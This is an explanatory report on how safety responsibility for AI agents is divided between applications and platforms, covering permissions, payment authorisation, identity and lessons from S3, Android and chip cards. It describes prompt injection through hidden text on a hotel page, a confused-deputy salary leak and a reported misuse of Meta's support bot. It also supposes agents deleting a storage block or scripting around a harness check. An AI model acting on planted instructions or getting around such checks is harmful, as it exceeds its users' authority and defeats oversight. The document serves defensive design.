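# How responsibility for AI agent safety is likely to shift between applications and platforms

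## What are the application and the platform of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to complete a task. A chatbot asked about hotels in Lisbon returns text, while an agent with a browser and a payment card can book a room. Whether it books a suitable room depends partly on the model and partly on other software, usually from several companies. Some of that software belongs to the application, which is a product with one use, such as booking travel or writing code. The rest belongs to platforms, which are systems that serve many products at once: the service that runs the agent, the operating system, the system that checks credentials, and the cloud that stores the files.

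Safety measures can be built into either the application or the platform. The maker of a travel application can stop its own agent from paying without permission, and a payment network can impose a similar rule on every agent that pays through it. The choice now affects a lot of software. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing agents, since the launch in May 2026. The count is Microsoft's own, and a registered agent may do very little, but few organisations could write careful rules for so many agents one at a time.

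### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts its plan and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. In the paper's example, an employee asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Without the figure for the cap, the agent asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Once the employee agrees, it reads the policy, changes its plan and continues.

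Unlike older automation, an agent chooses its steps as it runs. Jia'an Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, contrasts agents with "agentic workflows". In a workflow, the developer writes the sequence of steps and the model fills in some of them, whereas an agent's developer writes only the conditions under which the model may choose its own sequence. A safety rule for a workflow can therefore apply to a particular step, but a rule for an agent has to cover whatever the model might propose.

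Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. Liu calculates that, if errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The calculation leaves out the adjusting part of the loop, where an agent can notice and repair a failure, so it illustrates the risk of long tasks better than it predicts actual failure rates.

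Anthropic divides an agent into four components:

- The model supplies the reasoning. In the expenses example it reads the receipts and works out what to do about the flagged charge.
- The harness holds the instructions and limits that the model works under. It might tell the model to flag any amount over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim until the user confirms it.
- Tools are the services that the model can use, such as email or the expense system. Without them the agent could read a receipt but could not file it.
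- The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. An agent on a corporate laptop inside the company network can reach different data from the same agent on a personal phone.

For questions of responsibility, it is useful to define the "harness" as the software around the model that gives it instructions, passes its requests to tools and applies limits. Each request, such as one to read a file or make a payment, is a tool call, which other software carries out or refuses. Engineers often use "harness" more broadly. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses the term to cover the loop itself, the tools and the handling of context (the information the model receives at each turn) as well.

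Because of that gap between request and action, a safe model does not guarantee a safe agent. Anthropic warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. The harness also affects ordinary performance. Liu cites the WildClawBench benchmark, on which GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in the Claude Code harness and 56.8% in the Codex harness. Liu cautions that such comparisons do not cleanly isolate the harness's effect, and they measure task success, not safety. Still, a buyer may learn less about a product from its model's test results than they expect.

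### Where the platform begins

Liu separates the harness from two things that people often confuse with it. The environment is the world that the agent works on: files, browsers, databases. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent, such as an application marketplace or a company's interface for renting its models. The harness sits between them and turns the model's output into action. (Liu's environment is a little narrower than Anthropic's, which also includes the product that the agent runs in.)

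Liu's sense of "platform" is too narrow for the question of who does the safety work. A marketplace delivers an agent without controlling its individual actions, but many systems that the industry calls platforms do control them. In the wider sense, a platform is any system that many agent applications run on or act through. This includes agent runtimes (services that operate the loop), operating systems, identity systems, cloud services, and payment networks that agents from many makers can pay through.

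On the wider definition, a harness can be part of a platform, and the history of Anthropic's products shows how this can happen. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), when the company opened Claude to them in 2023, developers sent text and received text, and anyone who wanted an agent had to build the loop themselves. Anthropic then built a harness for Claude Code, its own coding agent, and released it as a kit for other developers. Its newer service, Claude Managed Agents, runs the harness for them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, the customer defines the tasks, tools and guardrails, while the service runs the agent, manages credentials and recovers from errors. Notion and Asana, which make workplace software, have built agent features on the service.

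So a job that each application maker once did for itself is now a service that platforms sell. Both accounts come from the seller, and the move is not universal. Anthropic accepts that a self-built loop makes sense for agents that need full customisation, and it lets customers of the managed service run code on infrastructure they control.

Other platforms manage agents that run elsewhere. A company might build sales agents on Salesforce and data agents on Databricks, each with its own console. Microsoft connects these agents to Agent 365 and gives each one an agent identity, a credential that distinguishes the agent's actions from those of the person it acts for. Security staff can then restrict a suspicious agent without locking the employee out. Microsoft said it would finish extending these identities to agents on a list of outside platforms, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in December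 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes a similar Amazon cloud product, AWS IAM for Agents, which gives a verifiable identity to every agent and every sub-agent working under it. One agent may therefore have a model from one company, a runtime from a second and an identity from a third.

A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an application or a platform. Microsoft presented Copilot as the operating system for work at its Ignite conference in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). Copilot is also an application that office workers open and type into.

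### One company, several roles

A model provider trains and supplies the model, a platform operator runs a shared system, an application maker sells a product for a particular use, and a deployer uses an agent in its own work or service. One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic fills the first three with its Claude models, Managed Agents and products such as Claude Code. Microsoft does too, and Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) lists Microsoft's own models alongside Agent 365, the Foundry platform and the Copilot applications. It also reports that Foundry will offer GPT-6.2, so Microsoft distributes other companies' models as well.

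Agoda, a travel booking company, controls its inventory and booking screens but did not train the models its assistant uses. The assistant relies on OpenAI's models for conversation and on Google's Gemini, with data from Google Maps, for restaurants and sights, according to a company release in The Tribune, *Agodas AI Assistant Brings Travel Planning and Booking into One Conversation*.

Agoda's position is the common one. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. At one end of the range, OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. In principle it can coordinate safety from end to end, though it has limited control over what happens when the agent uses somebody else's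 tool. At the other end, HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot supplies the orchestration, OpenAI supplies the model, and the business decides what the agent is for. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of the platform and the business user, in which neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

### Permissions, oversight and recovery

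Permissions determine what an agent may do and under what conditions. Liu frames this as the question of when an action the model proposes may be carried out. In Anthropic's applications, the user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

Human oversight is a person's ability to see what an agent is doing, to approve or refuse its actions, and to stop it. It overlaps with permissions at the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse an action before it happens. The permission setting determines when the prompt appears, but the prompt provides oversight only if the person reads it. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Claude Code's Plan Mode instead shows the user the whole plan at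 the start to edit and approve.

Incident recovery means limiting the damage after something goes wrong, finding out what happened and putting things right. Part of this is technical. Saved checkpoints and a record of every tool call let an agent resume after a crash. Reversing a task's effects is much harder than resuming the task. For example, even a perfect log can't retrieve an email sent to the wrong client.

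Each of these duties has three separable parts: the mechanism that enforces a rule, the policy that sets what the rule says, and accountability for the result. With the calendar, Anthropic supplies the setting (mechanism) and the user picks "always allow" (policy). If the agent then invites a competitor to a confidential meeting, who is accountable, if anyone, depends on contracts and law. The setting and the user's choice don't settle that by themselves. The law also has its own names for the parties.

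These parts can move between the application and the platform one at a time. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, including those of Salesforce and Zapier, generally offer guardrails as optional modules, so the platform provides the mechanism and the customer sets the policy. Default settings make this division less clear. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for an agent's actions unless the customer changes the setting, so HubSpot has in effect chosen the policy for customers who keep the default.

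When a safety mechanism moves between the application and the platform, accountability can stay where it was or become hard to assign. Staufer and colleagues argue that splitting an agent across companies leaves no single company clearly responsible. They infer this from how the products fit together, not from actual disputes, so their work shows a risk that nobody will take responsibility, but not how often that happens. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that harm can emerge from a chain of steps across developers, platforms and deployers that no audit of a single component can reconstruct. A claim that "safety is moving to the platform" therefore means little unless it specifies which part is moving, such as the mechanism or the accountability.

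### A business trip

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a hotel for a client meeting. The agent reads her calendar to find the dates, compares hotels, pays for a room with a company card and emails the itinerary to her and the client. Each step uses a different system, and some steps are easier to reverse than others.

Products close to this already exist. PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026) reports that American Express Global Business Travel has launched an integration inside Claude. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a real purchase in which Booked AI's agent found a flight through Travelport, a travel distribution system, and the customer approved the flight and its price. Mastercard's system then tied the payment to that approval, so a mismatch would have blocked the payment. Another company, Basis Theory,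 held the card details, and the agent never received the card number. The airline remained the merchant. This was a single transaction, described largely by the companies that took part, but it shows that one booking can involve several companies.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for payments that agents make, spells out the payment step. Applied to the trip, it works like this:

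1. The hotel sends the agent a signed statement of the booking and its price.
2. The agent prepares two authorisations, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model, shows both to the traveller and obtains her signature.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment authorisation before it releases a payment credential.
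5. The hotel checks that the approved purchase matches its own offer, and its payment processor checks that the credential covers that purchase.

The traveller need not be present for the final purchase. She can sign constraints beforehand, such as a maximum price and a range of dates. The agent then signs the purchase, and the other parties check it against her constraints.

AP2's *core concepts* adds the payment network and the card issuer to the parties. With the rest of the trip included, the list looks like this:

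| Party | One decision it controls |
|---|---|
| Traveller | Which trip to ask for |
| Employer (the deployer) | The most an employee may spend per night |
| Maker of the travel application | Whether its agent must ask before paying |
| Model provider | How it trains the model to respond to an unclear request |
| Operator of the agent runtime | How strictly to isolate one customer's session from another's |
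| Operator of the identity system | How an agent proves whom it acts for |
| Calendar and email provider | Whether to offer agents read-only access |
| Hotel | Its prices and cancellation terms |
| Credential provider | Whether this agent may use this card |
| Payment processor | Whether the payment credential covers this booking |
| Payment network | Which agent payments its rules allow |
| Card issuer | Whether to approve the charge |

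One company may appear in several rows. Under AP2, a company with more than one payment role takes on the responsibilities of each, though it may delegate them.

Now suppose that the calendar entry reads only "Cambridge", and the agent books a room in Massachusetts for a meeting in England. The agent's identity is valid, the price is under the employer's cap and the payment matches the signed authorisation, so every mechanism has worked. The record shows the traveller's approval if she signed for that particular booking. But she may have signed only a price and some dates, in which case the agent kept within her constraints and still booked the wrong room. AP2's documentation lists who might be to blame for a mistaken purchase: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the payment network and the payment service between them. Version 0.2 of the protocol defines the signed evidence that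 these parties can bring to a dispute, but how to resolve the dispute is outside its scope.

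## How did safety duties move in cloud storage, phones and card payments?

Platform companies had to decide who should do safety work before AI agents existed. Amazon changed the access settings on its cloud storage in 2018 and again in 2023. In 2015, Google changed how Android phones ask for permission, and the American card networks changed who pays for counterfeit fraud. The card networks' case is harder to interpret than the other two, but also more useful, because only the card networks changed who bears the loss.

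### Cloud storage: Amazon S3

Amazon S3, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), stores files in containers called buckets. A company might keep its website's pictures in one bucket and its customer records in another. According to *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, AWS's announcement of the 2018 change, new buckets have always been private. A customer could let anyone on the internet read a bucket's files by using either an access control list (ACL), which grants access to particular accounts or to everyone, or a bucket policy, which is a set of written rules.

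Keeping data private was therefore the customer's job, and many customers got it wrong. AWSInsider (2018), a trade publication, presented the new feature as a response to a series of leaks from mismanaged buckets. Buckets were private by default, and in each case somebody had opened the one that leaked. The default gave no protection when someone opened a bucket by mistake, or opened it for a good reason and forgot what else was inside.

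AWS tried warnings first. In 2017 it began labeling public buckets in the console, the web page where customers manage the service, and sorting them to the top of the list. It also made its permission checker free. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* said that none of this seemed to work, though it added that the leaks weren't Amazon's fault. This is a trade journalist's impression, not a measurement, but AWS evidently thought it needed something stronger than warnings.

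Block Public Access, which AWS released in November 2018, has four settings, two for ACLs and two for policies. In each pair, one setting blocks new grants of public access and the other stops existing grants from taking effect. A customer can apply the settings to one bucket or to a whole account, and a bucket's settings cannot override the account's. AWS also now uses an automated reasoning system to determine whether a policy counts as public, a judgement that customers previously made themselves.

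From 2018, every new bucket that a customer created in the console had all four settings switched on. For more than four years, buckets created with scripts, templates and other programs did not get this protection automatically, and no person saw on-screen warnings when a program created one. AWS's *Heads-Up* announced that the default would cover these buckets too. The rollout began on 5 April 2023 and had reached every region by 28 April, according to AWS (2023).

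Much responsibility stayed with the customer even after 2023. Existing buckets did not change, as AWS (2022) stated when it announced the plan. Customers who want a public bucket can still delete the block if they have permission. Until they do, any attempt to set a public policy fails with an "access denied" error.

The new default also created work for customers. Owners of the few applications that need public buckets must now enable public access explicitly, and AWS (2022) warned them that they might have to update scripts and templates. Each company also has to decide who may remove the block. AWS now lets a company enforce the block across all its accounts with a single policy, which moves that decision from individual teams to a central administrator.

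In its 2018 and 2023 announcements, AWS didn't offer to compensate anyone for a leak or give figures for leaks before and after. The design could plausibly reduce accidental exposure, but the announcements don't show how much it prevented.

### Phones: Android permissions

In 2011 the user was the main safeguard against a harmful Android app. Google relied on permissions and did not review apps before people installed them, according to *Android Permissions*, a 2012 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues. A developer listed the resources an app needed, such as the camera or contacts, and Android showed the user the list just before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Android never showed it again during normal use. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and the official store held more than 250,000 apps.

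Felt and colleagues tested whether people noticed and understood these lists. To test attention, they recruited 25 Android users near San Francisco and asked each to install a coupon app on their own phone while describing what they were doing. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. After each participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

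Of the 24 people in this part of the analysis, 4 (17%) had looked at the permissions, 10 knew the list existed but had not looked, and 10 did not know it existed. The margin of error for the 17% is wide (5% to 37%), but in a separate internet survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

Understanding was worse. Each survey respondent saw three randomly chosen permissions and picked what each one allowed. Only 8 of the 302 who answered all three questions got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, though about half of all answers included at least one correct choice. Some of the errors came from the design. Android displayed the permission to place phone calls under a large heading about services that cost money. Of the 83 people who got that question, 30 correctly said that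 the app could place calls, and 27 thought that it could charge purchases to their credit card.

Two other findings suggest that asking users to read more carefully would not have been enough. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it and had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspected warning fatigue, because about 90% of apps showed such warnings. They also found that any app could view or edit the phone's photo library without asking for permission, so reading the list would not have revealed that risk.

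The permission system did help some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect other users by writing about bad apps in reviews, which 71% of survey respondents said they had consulted in some form.

Android 6.0, which Google released in 2015, required apps written for that version to request sensitive access, such as to the camera, contacts or location, while running rather than at installation. Users can refuse a request and keep the app, or agree and change their mind later in the settings. Google also sorted permissions by risk, and Android grants the lower-risk ones, including internet access, at installation without asking.

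Google took over part of the policy by choosing which kinds of access required the user's approval, while users still decided whether to give it. Developers still had to declare what their apps needed, but they now also had to pick a sensible moment to ask and write code that could handle a refusal. As with S3, the change applied only partly to what already existed. Users installing apps written for earlier versions still had to grant all the requested permissions or none, although they could later switch off individual ones.

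A request that appears when someone taps "take a photo" is easier to understand than a line in a list. The 2012 figures describe the system that Google replaced, so they don't show whether people read these newer requests. Dropping the question about internet access lost little informed consent, because only 12 of the 109 people who saw that permission in the survey fully understood it. But an app that has permission to read a user's contacts can now also send them to its maker without asking the user separately.

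### Payment cards: the chip liability shift

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes a copy almost useless. This works only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. The industry calls the technology EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

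Before October 2015, the issuer (the bank that supplied the card) generally paid for fraud in American shops, so a shop that bought a new terminal would mostly have saved the bank money. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that the card networks changed who would pay rather than ordering anyone to adopt chips. From 1 October 2015, the merchant bore the loss from a counterfeit card if the issuer had put a chip on the original card and the merchant had no terminal to read it. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the issuer generally still paid. Visa's leaflet for merchants, *EMV Liability Shift*, summed up the rule as holding liable whichever party had not adopted the technology.

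When a cardholder reports a payment they did not make, the card's issuer decides whether the network's rules make the merchant liable. If so, the merchant's payment processor takes the money from the merchant's account in a chargeback. The merchant can dispute the chargeback and sometimes gets the money back.

Hayashi and colleagues used payment processors' records to compare a year before the change with the first year after it. Merchants' losses from in-person fraud, as a share of sales, rose sixfold on payments that did not use a PIN. Almost all of the loss came from magnetic-stripe payments, on which merchants lost more than 9 cents per $100, compared with about 0.02 cents per $100 when a chip card was used at a chip terminal. Fraud on stripe payments had not increased over the period, so most of the merchants' new losses were ones that banks used to bear.

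Some merchants paid even though they had bought the chip terminals the networks wanted. A terminal had to be certified before it could process chip payments, and small and medium-sized shops stayed liable while they waited in the queue for certification. Hayashi and colleagues thought that processors might have put large merchants first.

Visa responded by moving part of the liability back to card issuers. From July 2016, issuers could no longer charge merchants for counterfeit fraud under $25. From that October, they also had to absorb the losses on an account after ten fraudulent payments. Both limits were due to last until April 2018. Visa kept the overall policy, but its response shows that a platform operator can reverse a transfer of responsibility when the people who receive it can't yet do the job.

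#### What happened to the fraud

The early results looked good. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Over the same year, counterfeit card fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion (Federal Reserve, 2018), and the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%.

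In a 2025 briefing on debit cards, the Kansas City Fed distinguished two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally relied on signatures, while networks such as STAR and NYCE grew out of cash machines and traditionally relied on PINs. Another briefing, from February 2026, extended the estimates to 2023.

| Counterfeit debit fraud, cents per $100 of in-person spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
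|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| STAR, NYCE and similar networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

In Australia and France the rate was around 0.1 cents in 2021, for debit and credit cards together. The American figures leave out credit cards and come from reports by the larger debit issuers, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large for these differences to explain. By 2022 nearly 90% of in-person debit spending in the United States used a chip.

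One likely reason is that American cards kept the magnetic stripe. A criminal can fit a hidden device to a fuel pump or cash machine, copy the stripe and make a card with a deliberately broken chip. When the chip fails, a modern terminal may read the stripe instead. The Kansas City Fed offers this as a partial explanation for the rise after 2017. The United States also never required PINs as widely as other countries, which helps to explain why fraud with lost and stolen cards rose too.

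Gerdes and colleagues found that remote card fraud, mostly online, grew from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion in the year that in-person fraud fell, which suggests that criminals moved online. However, Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip Cards*, found no sudden jump in the rate for debit cards. On Visa-type networks, the rate had already climbed from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before the chip rule, and it rose more slowly in the two years afterwards. Australia and France, among others, did see a jump when they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because stripe fraud still worked. Some fraud probably did move online, but the chip rule was not the main cause of a rise that had begun before it.

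For online purchases, by contrast, the merchant generally pays for fraud unless the cardholder has passed an extra identity check known as 3D Secure, such as a one-time password, in which case the issuer pays. Merchants can therefore shed liability by adding the check, though American merchants have used it less than European ones.

Formal liability also does not fully determine who pays for fraud. In the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, which covers in-person and online debit fraud at large issuers, the issuers' share of losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while the merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%. The cardholders' share rose from less than 1.8% to 21.8%, although the chip rule had not changed their liability. Hayashi found no change in regulations or network rules between 2011 and 2021 that would explain the cardholders'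 losses. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud, but nobody has established the cause.

### A default is different from liability

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. Liability is the duty to bear the loss when something goes wrong. A platform operator can change either one without changing the other.

| Change | If nobody does anything | Who bears the loss |
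|---|---|---|
| S3, 2023 | A new bucket refuses public access | No change in AWS's announcements |
| Android, 2015 | The app gets no sensitive access | No change: Android's permissions don't allocate losses |
| Chip cards, 2015 | The old terminal keeps working | The merchant, if the real card had a chip |

AWS's default protected even customers who had never heard of it, and it required no equipment or cooperation. It did not change AWS's responsibility for a leak. At most, it changed how a leak would look afterwards, because a customer must now remove a block before exposing a new bucket and will presumably find it harder to call the exposure an accident.

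The chip rule gave merchants a reason to pay for chip terminals, and American shops replaced their old ones without a government order. The rule did not protect anyone by itself, because a merchant could keep an old terminal for years and absorb the fraud losses. Such a rule can also be unfair in a way that a default is not, because a party may be liable for a failure it cannot prevent, as shops waiting for certification were.

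The card networks, which are the platform in this case, wrote the rule, but the losses fell on issuers, merchants and cardholders. Responsibility moved from banks to shops, which are closer to application makers than to platforms. A platform operator can therefore gain a great deal of control over safety while others bear the losses.

### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

S3, Android and the chip rule all deal with known functions: reading a bucket, using a camera, accepting a card. Engineers can describe the unwanted event in advance, precisely enough for AWS to test for it automatically. An agent can cause the same harm by combining actions that are each allowed. Suppose a sales agent is allowed to read customer records in a private bucket and edit the company's public website. If it pastes the records into a web page to answer a question about the firm's clients, the data are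 as exposed as in the old leaks, even though the bucket is still private and every S3 setting is correct.

A phone app that reads contacts and sends them over the internet also combines two permissions. But the developer fixed that combination in the app's code, so the app tends to behave the same way on many phones, and one careful user can warn the others. The permissions an agent combines vary from task to task, so a good review from someone who used it to plan a holiday is weak evidence about what it will do with a payroll file.

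Even the S3 block works differently for an agent. The "access denied" error gives a person a chance to notice a mistake. An agent that adjusts its plan after every failure might treat the error as one more obstacle and delete the block, if its credentials allow that. The default still helps, but only if somebody has applied an old remedy and withheld the agent's permission to delete the block.

The Android study applies better to agents, since they also rely on approval prompts and people also tire of them. An agent's prompt can describe a single action, which should make it clearer than a list of permissions at installation. But a long task may produce dozens of prompts, and Felt and colleagues found that people stopped paying attention even to a page they saw only when they installed an app.

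Of the three, card liability is the hardest to copy for AI agents. The chip rule worked because a network could check a simple fact, whether the merchant's terminal could read the chip. It also applied to payments the cardholder had never authorised. Gerdes and colleagues define payments fraud in that way, excluding accidental payments caused by human error or a computer glitch. The traveller whose agent booked a room in the wrong Cambridge had authorised the payment, and nobody had deceived anyone. A payment network could make a hotel liable for failing to check an agent's signed authorisation, much as networks made shops liable for old terminals. That would deal with forged approvals, but the traveller would still have a valid booking in the wrong Cambridge.

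## Who decides what an agent may do?

When a booking agent tries to pay for a hotel room, other software approves or blocks the payment. That software has to determine which agent sent the request, whom the agent is working for and what that person has allowed. As in the business trip example, this information usually comes from several parties.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose that the meeting is in Cambridge, England, and the agent has found a room for €280. In a carefully designed system, the tool call that pays for the room goes through seven steps:

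1. The agent identifies itself with its own credential, not with the traveller's password.
2. It presents evidence of delegation, which shows that the traveller gave it some of her authority for this task.
3. The system looks up the task-scoped permission, which is authority limited to one task. Here it covers a single hotel payment of up to €300.
4. A policy check compares the tool call with that permission and with the employer's rules. The check runs outside the model, so text that misleads the model can't also rewrite the check.
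5. If the call passes, a separate service supplies the card credential. The agent never needs to see the card number.
6. The system logs the agent, the traveller, the hotel, the amount and the result.
7. The permission expires. If the agent later tries to pay for a second room, the check refuses.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably meet all three of these conditions: people can trace each important action to a person, the action stays within what that person delegated, and that person can contest it afterwards.

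They also argue that the decision should be made at the tool call, not at login, because a broad permission granted earlier may cover actions that nobody had in mind. For the same reason, they separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take the specific action requested. A valid credential proves that a request came from the company's booking agent, but not that the agent may spend €280 of the company's money.

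Identity systems for agents are recent. According to Microsoft's documentation for its own system, Entra Agent ID, ordinary user accounts and app registrations suit agents badly because agents make their own decisions and can behave unpredictably. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) describes three ways for an agent to sign in: in its own right, on behalf of a user, or through a user account that belongs to the agent. The booking agent would most naturally act on the traveller's behalf. An agent that runs overnight in its own right has no user whose authority could limit it, so the organisation's rules have to set more of its limits.

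The system also concentrates some risk. In Entra, a "blueprint" holds the credentials for a group of agents, while each agent's own identity holds its permissions. Compass Security warns that an attacker who obtains the blueprint's credentials may gain control over every agent created from it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that somebody leads into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Suppose a company's personnel agent can read every salary, and a junior employee asks it what her manager earns. If the agent answers using its own access, she learns something she could not have looked up herself, even though every credential in the exchange is valid.

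Something similar may already have happened with a customer service bot. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. A support bot needs some power over accounts to be useful, so some risk of misuse is inherent.

An agent can also take instructions from a source with no authority. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the model will read. For example, a hotel's web page might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward the traveller's calendar to an outside address. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation as well as a weakness of the model, because the agent follows the page's instructions using the traveller's authority. They argue that the policy check should consider where the content that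 prompted an action came from, as well as who delegated the authority for it.

Separating trusted from untrusted text is hard in practice, because a model processes all its input together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

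Limiting the agent to what the requester could do herself solves the salary problem. It doesn't stop the hidden text on the hotel's page from getting the traveller's calendar sent to a stranger, since she is allowed to read her calendar and send email. A permission limited to the task would help more. Booking this trip requires emails only to the traveller and her client, so the check would block an email to a stranger. But if the hidden text recommended a worse hotel at €299, the agent could still book it without breaking any rule.

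### Combining the limits

When several parties limit an agent, a safe system allows only what all of them allow. In set notation, where ∩ means "the part these have in common":

effective authority = user's authority ∩ organisation's limits ∩ task grant

Suppose a traveller may spend up to €5,000 with her company card, her employer allows agents to spend up to €500 per booking, and she has told this agent to spend no more than €300. The agent may spend up to €300. The same rule applies to things other than money. If the employer permits six hotel chains and the traveller has ruled out two of them, the agent may book with the other four.

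*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating system layer for agents, applies almost the same rule to the developer's declared maximum, the operator's grant and the limits of the current context. It rejects adding the permissions together, because the most generous policy would then override the others and the booking agent would have €5,000 to spend.

A similar rule covers sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. A sub-agent must not have any authority that its parent lacks. The booking agent could start a sub-agent to compare hotels and let it search but not pay. It could not give the sub-agent access to the payroll system, because it has none itself. Zou and colleagues add that a sub-agent's authority should end no later than its parent's, that the chain of sub-agents should have a maximum depth, and that revoking the parent's identity should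 revoke every identity below it.

The subset rule does not control totals. If the booking agent starts two sub-agents and gives each €300, each has a proper subset of the parent's authority, but together they can spend €600. A limit per booking has the same weakness if the agent can make ten bookings. Somebody has to keep a running total across all sub-agents and bookings. Surapani and colleagues name limits on these totals as one of the two main gaps in current systems, along with enforcement while the agent runs.

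#### What the rule leaves open

The intersection rule determines whether the agent may pay €280, but not whether the hotel is a good choice. Like the room in the wrong Cambridge, a room two hours from the meeting or above a nightclub passes the check if the price is allowed. The employer could require a hotel within five kilometres of the meeting, but the check would then depend on the address in the calendar, which was the original problem. Zou and colleagues treat a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability problem, outside their security model.

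Somebody also has to write the limits, and general rules are often too vague for software to enforce. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. Of the 2,116 statements extracted from these files, 1,361 told the agent to do or not do something. About 17% of those concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as an instruction to explain changes before making them. The other 1,127 involved actions or file contents that software could observe.

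Of those 1,127 rules, 26.4% contained everything needed to enforce them. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, and 9.4% depended on the current task. A programmer can understand "Run the full test suite before committing," but a computer can't enforce it without the command that runs the tests. These rules come from coding projects, and a company's travel rules might be easier to write down. Still, an operating system maker can't supply a project's test command or a traveller's idea of a good hotel, so a platform can enforce such rules only after someone closer to the task has filled in the details.

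### Where the check can run

A system can check an agent's actions in the application, the harness, the operating system or the tool endpoint, which is the service that carries out the action. Surapani and colleagues include payment services, databases and email among tool endpoints. Different information about the action is available at each of the four places.

| Where the check runs | What it can check well | What it can miss |
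|---|---|---|
| Application | Whether the action suits the purpose, such as a hotel near the meeting | Actions by other applications, or by code that skips the check |
| Harness | The tool the agent asks for and the details of the request | What the tool does once it starts |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections on that computer | The purpose of an action, and changes inside remote services |
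| Tool provider | Every request to its own service | The agent's instructions, and what it does elsewhere |

Suppose a company forbids its coding agent to delete a data folder. A check in the harness can refuse a tool call that contains the delete command. But if the agent writes a script that deletes the folder and then asks to run the script, the harness receives only a request to run a file. The operating system can detect the deletion whichever program attempts it. If the folder is in someone else's cloud storage, however, the operating system may detect only an encrypted connection, and the storage provider is in the best position to refuse the deletion.

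Many agents don't yet have a strong check in any of these places. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming messages, so the access control has little protection if an attacker takes over the message handling. Operating systems have long separated such jobs, and Pirch and colleagues think the same techniques would fix many of the weaknesses they found, though they consider some agent capabilities insecure by design.

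Their results apply to agents that users run and extend themselves. They excluded coding agents because those have more tightly controlled surroundings.

### Can the agent skip the check?

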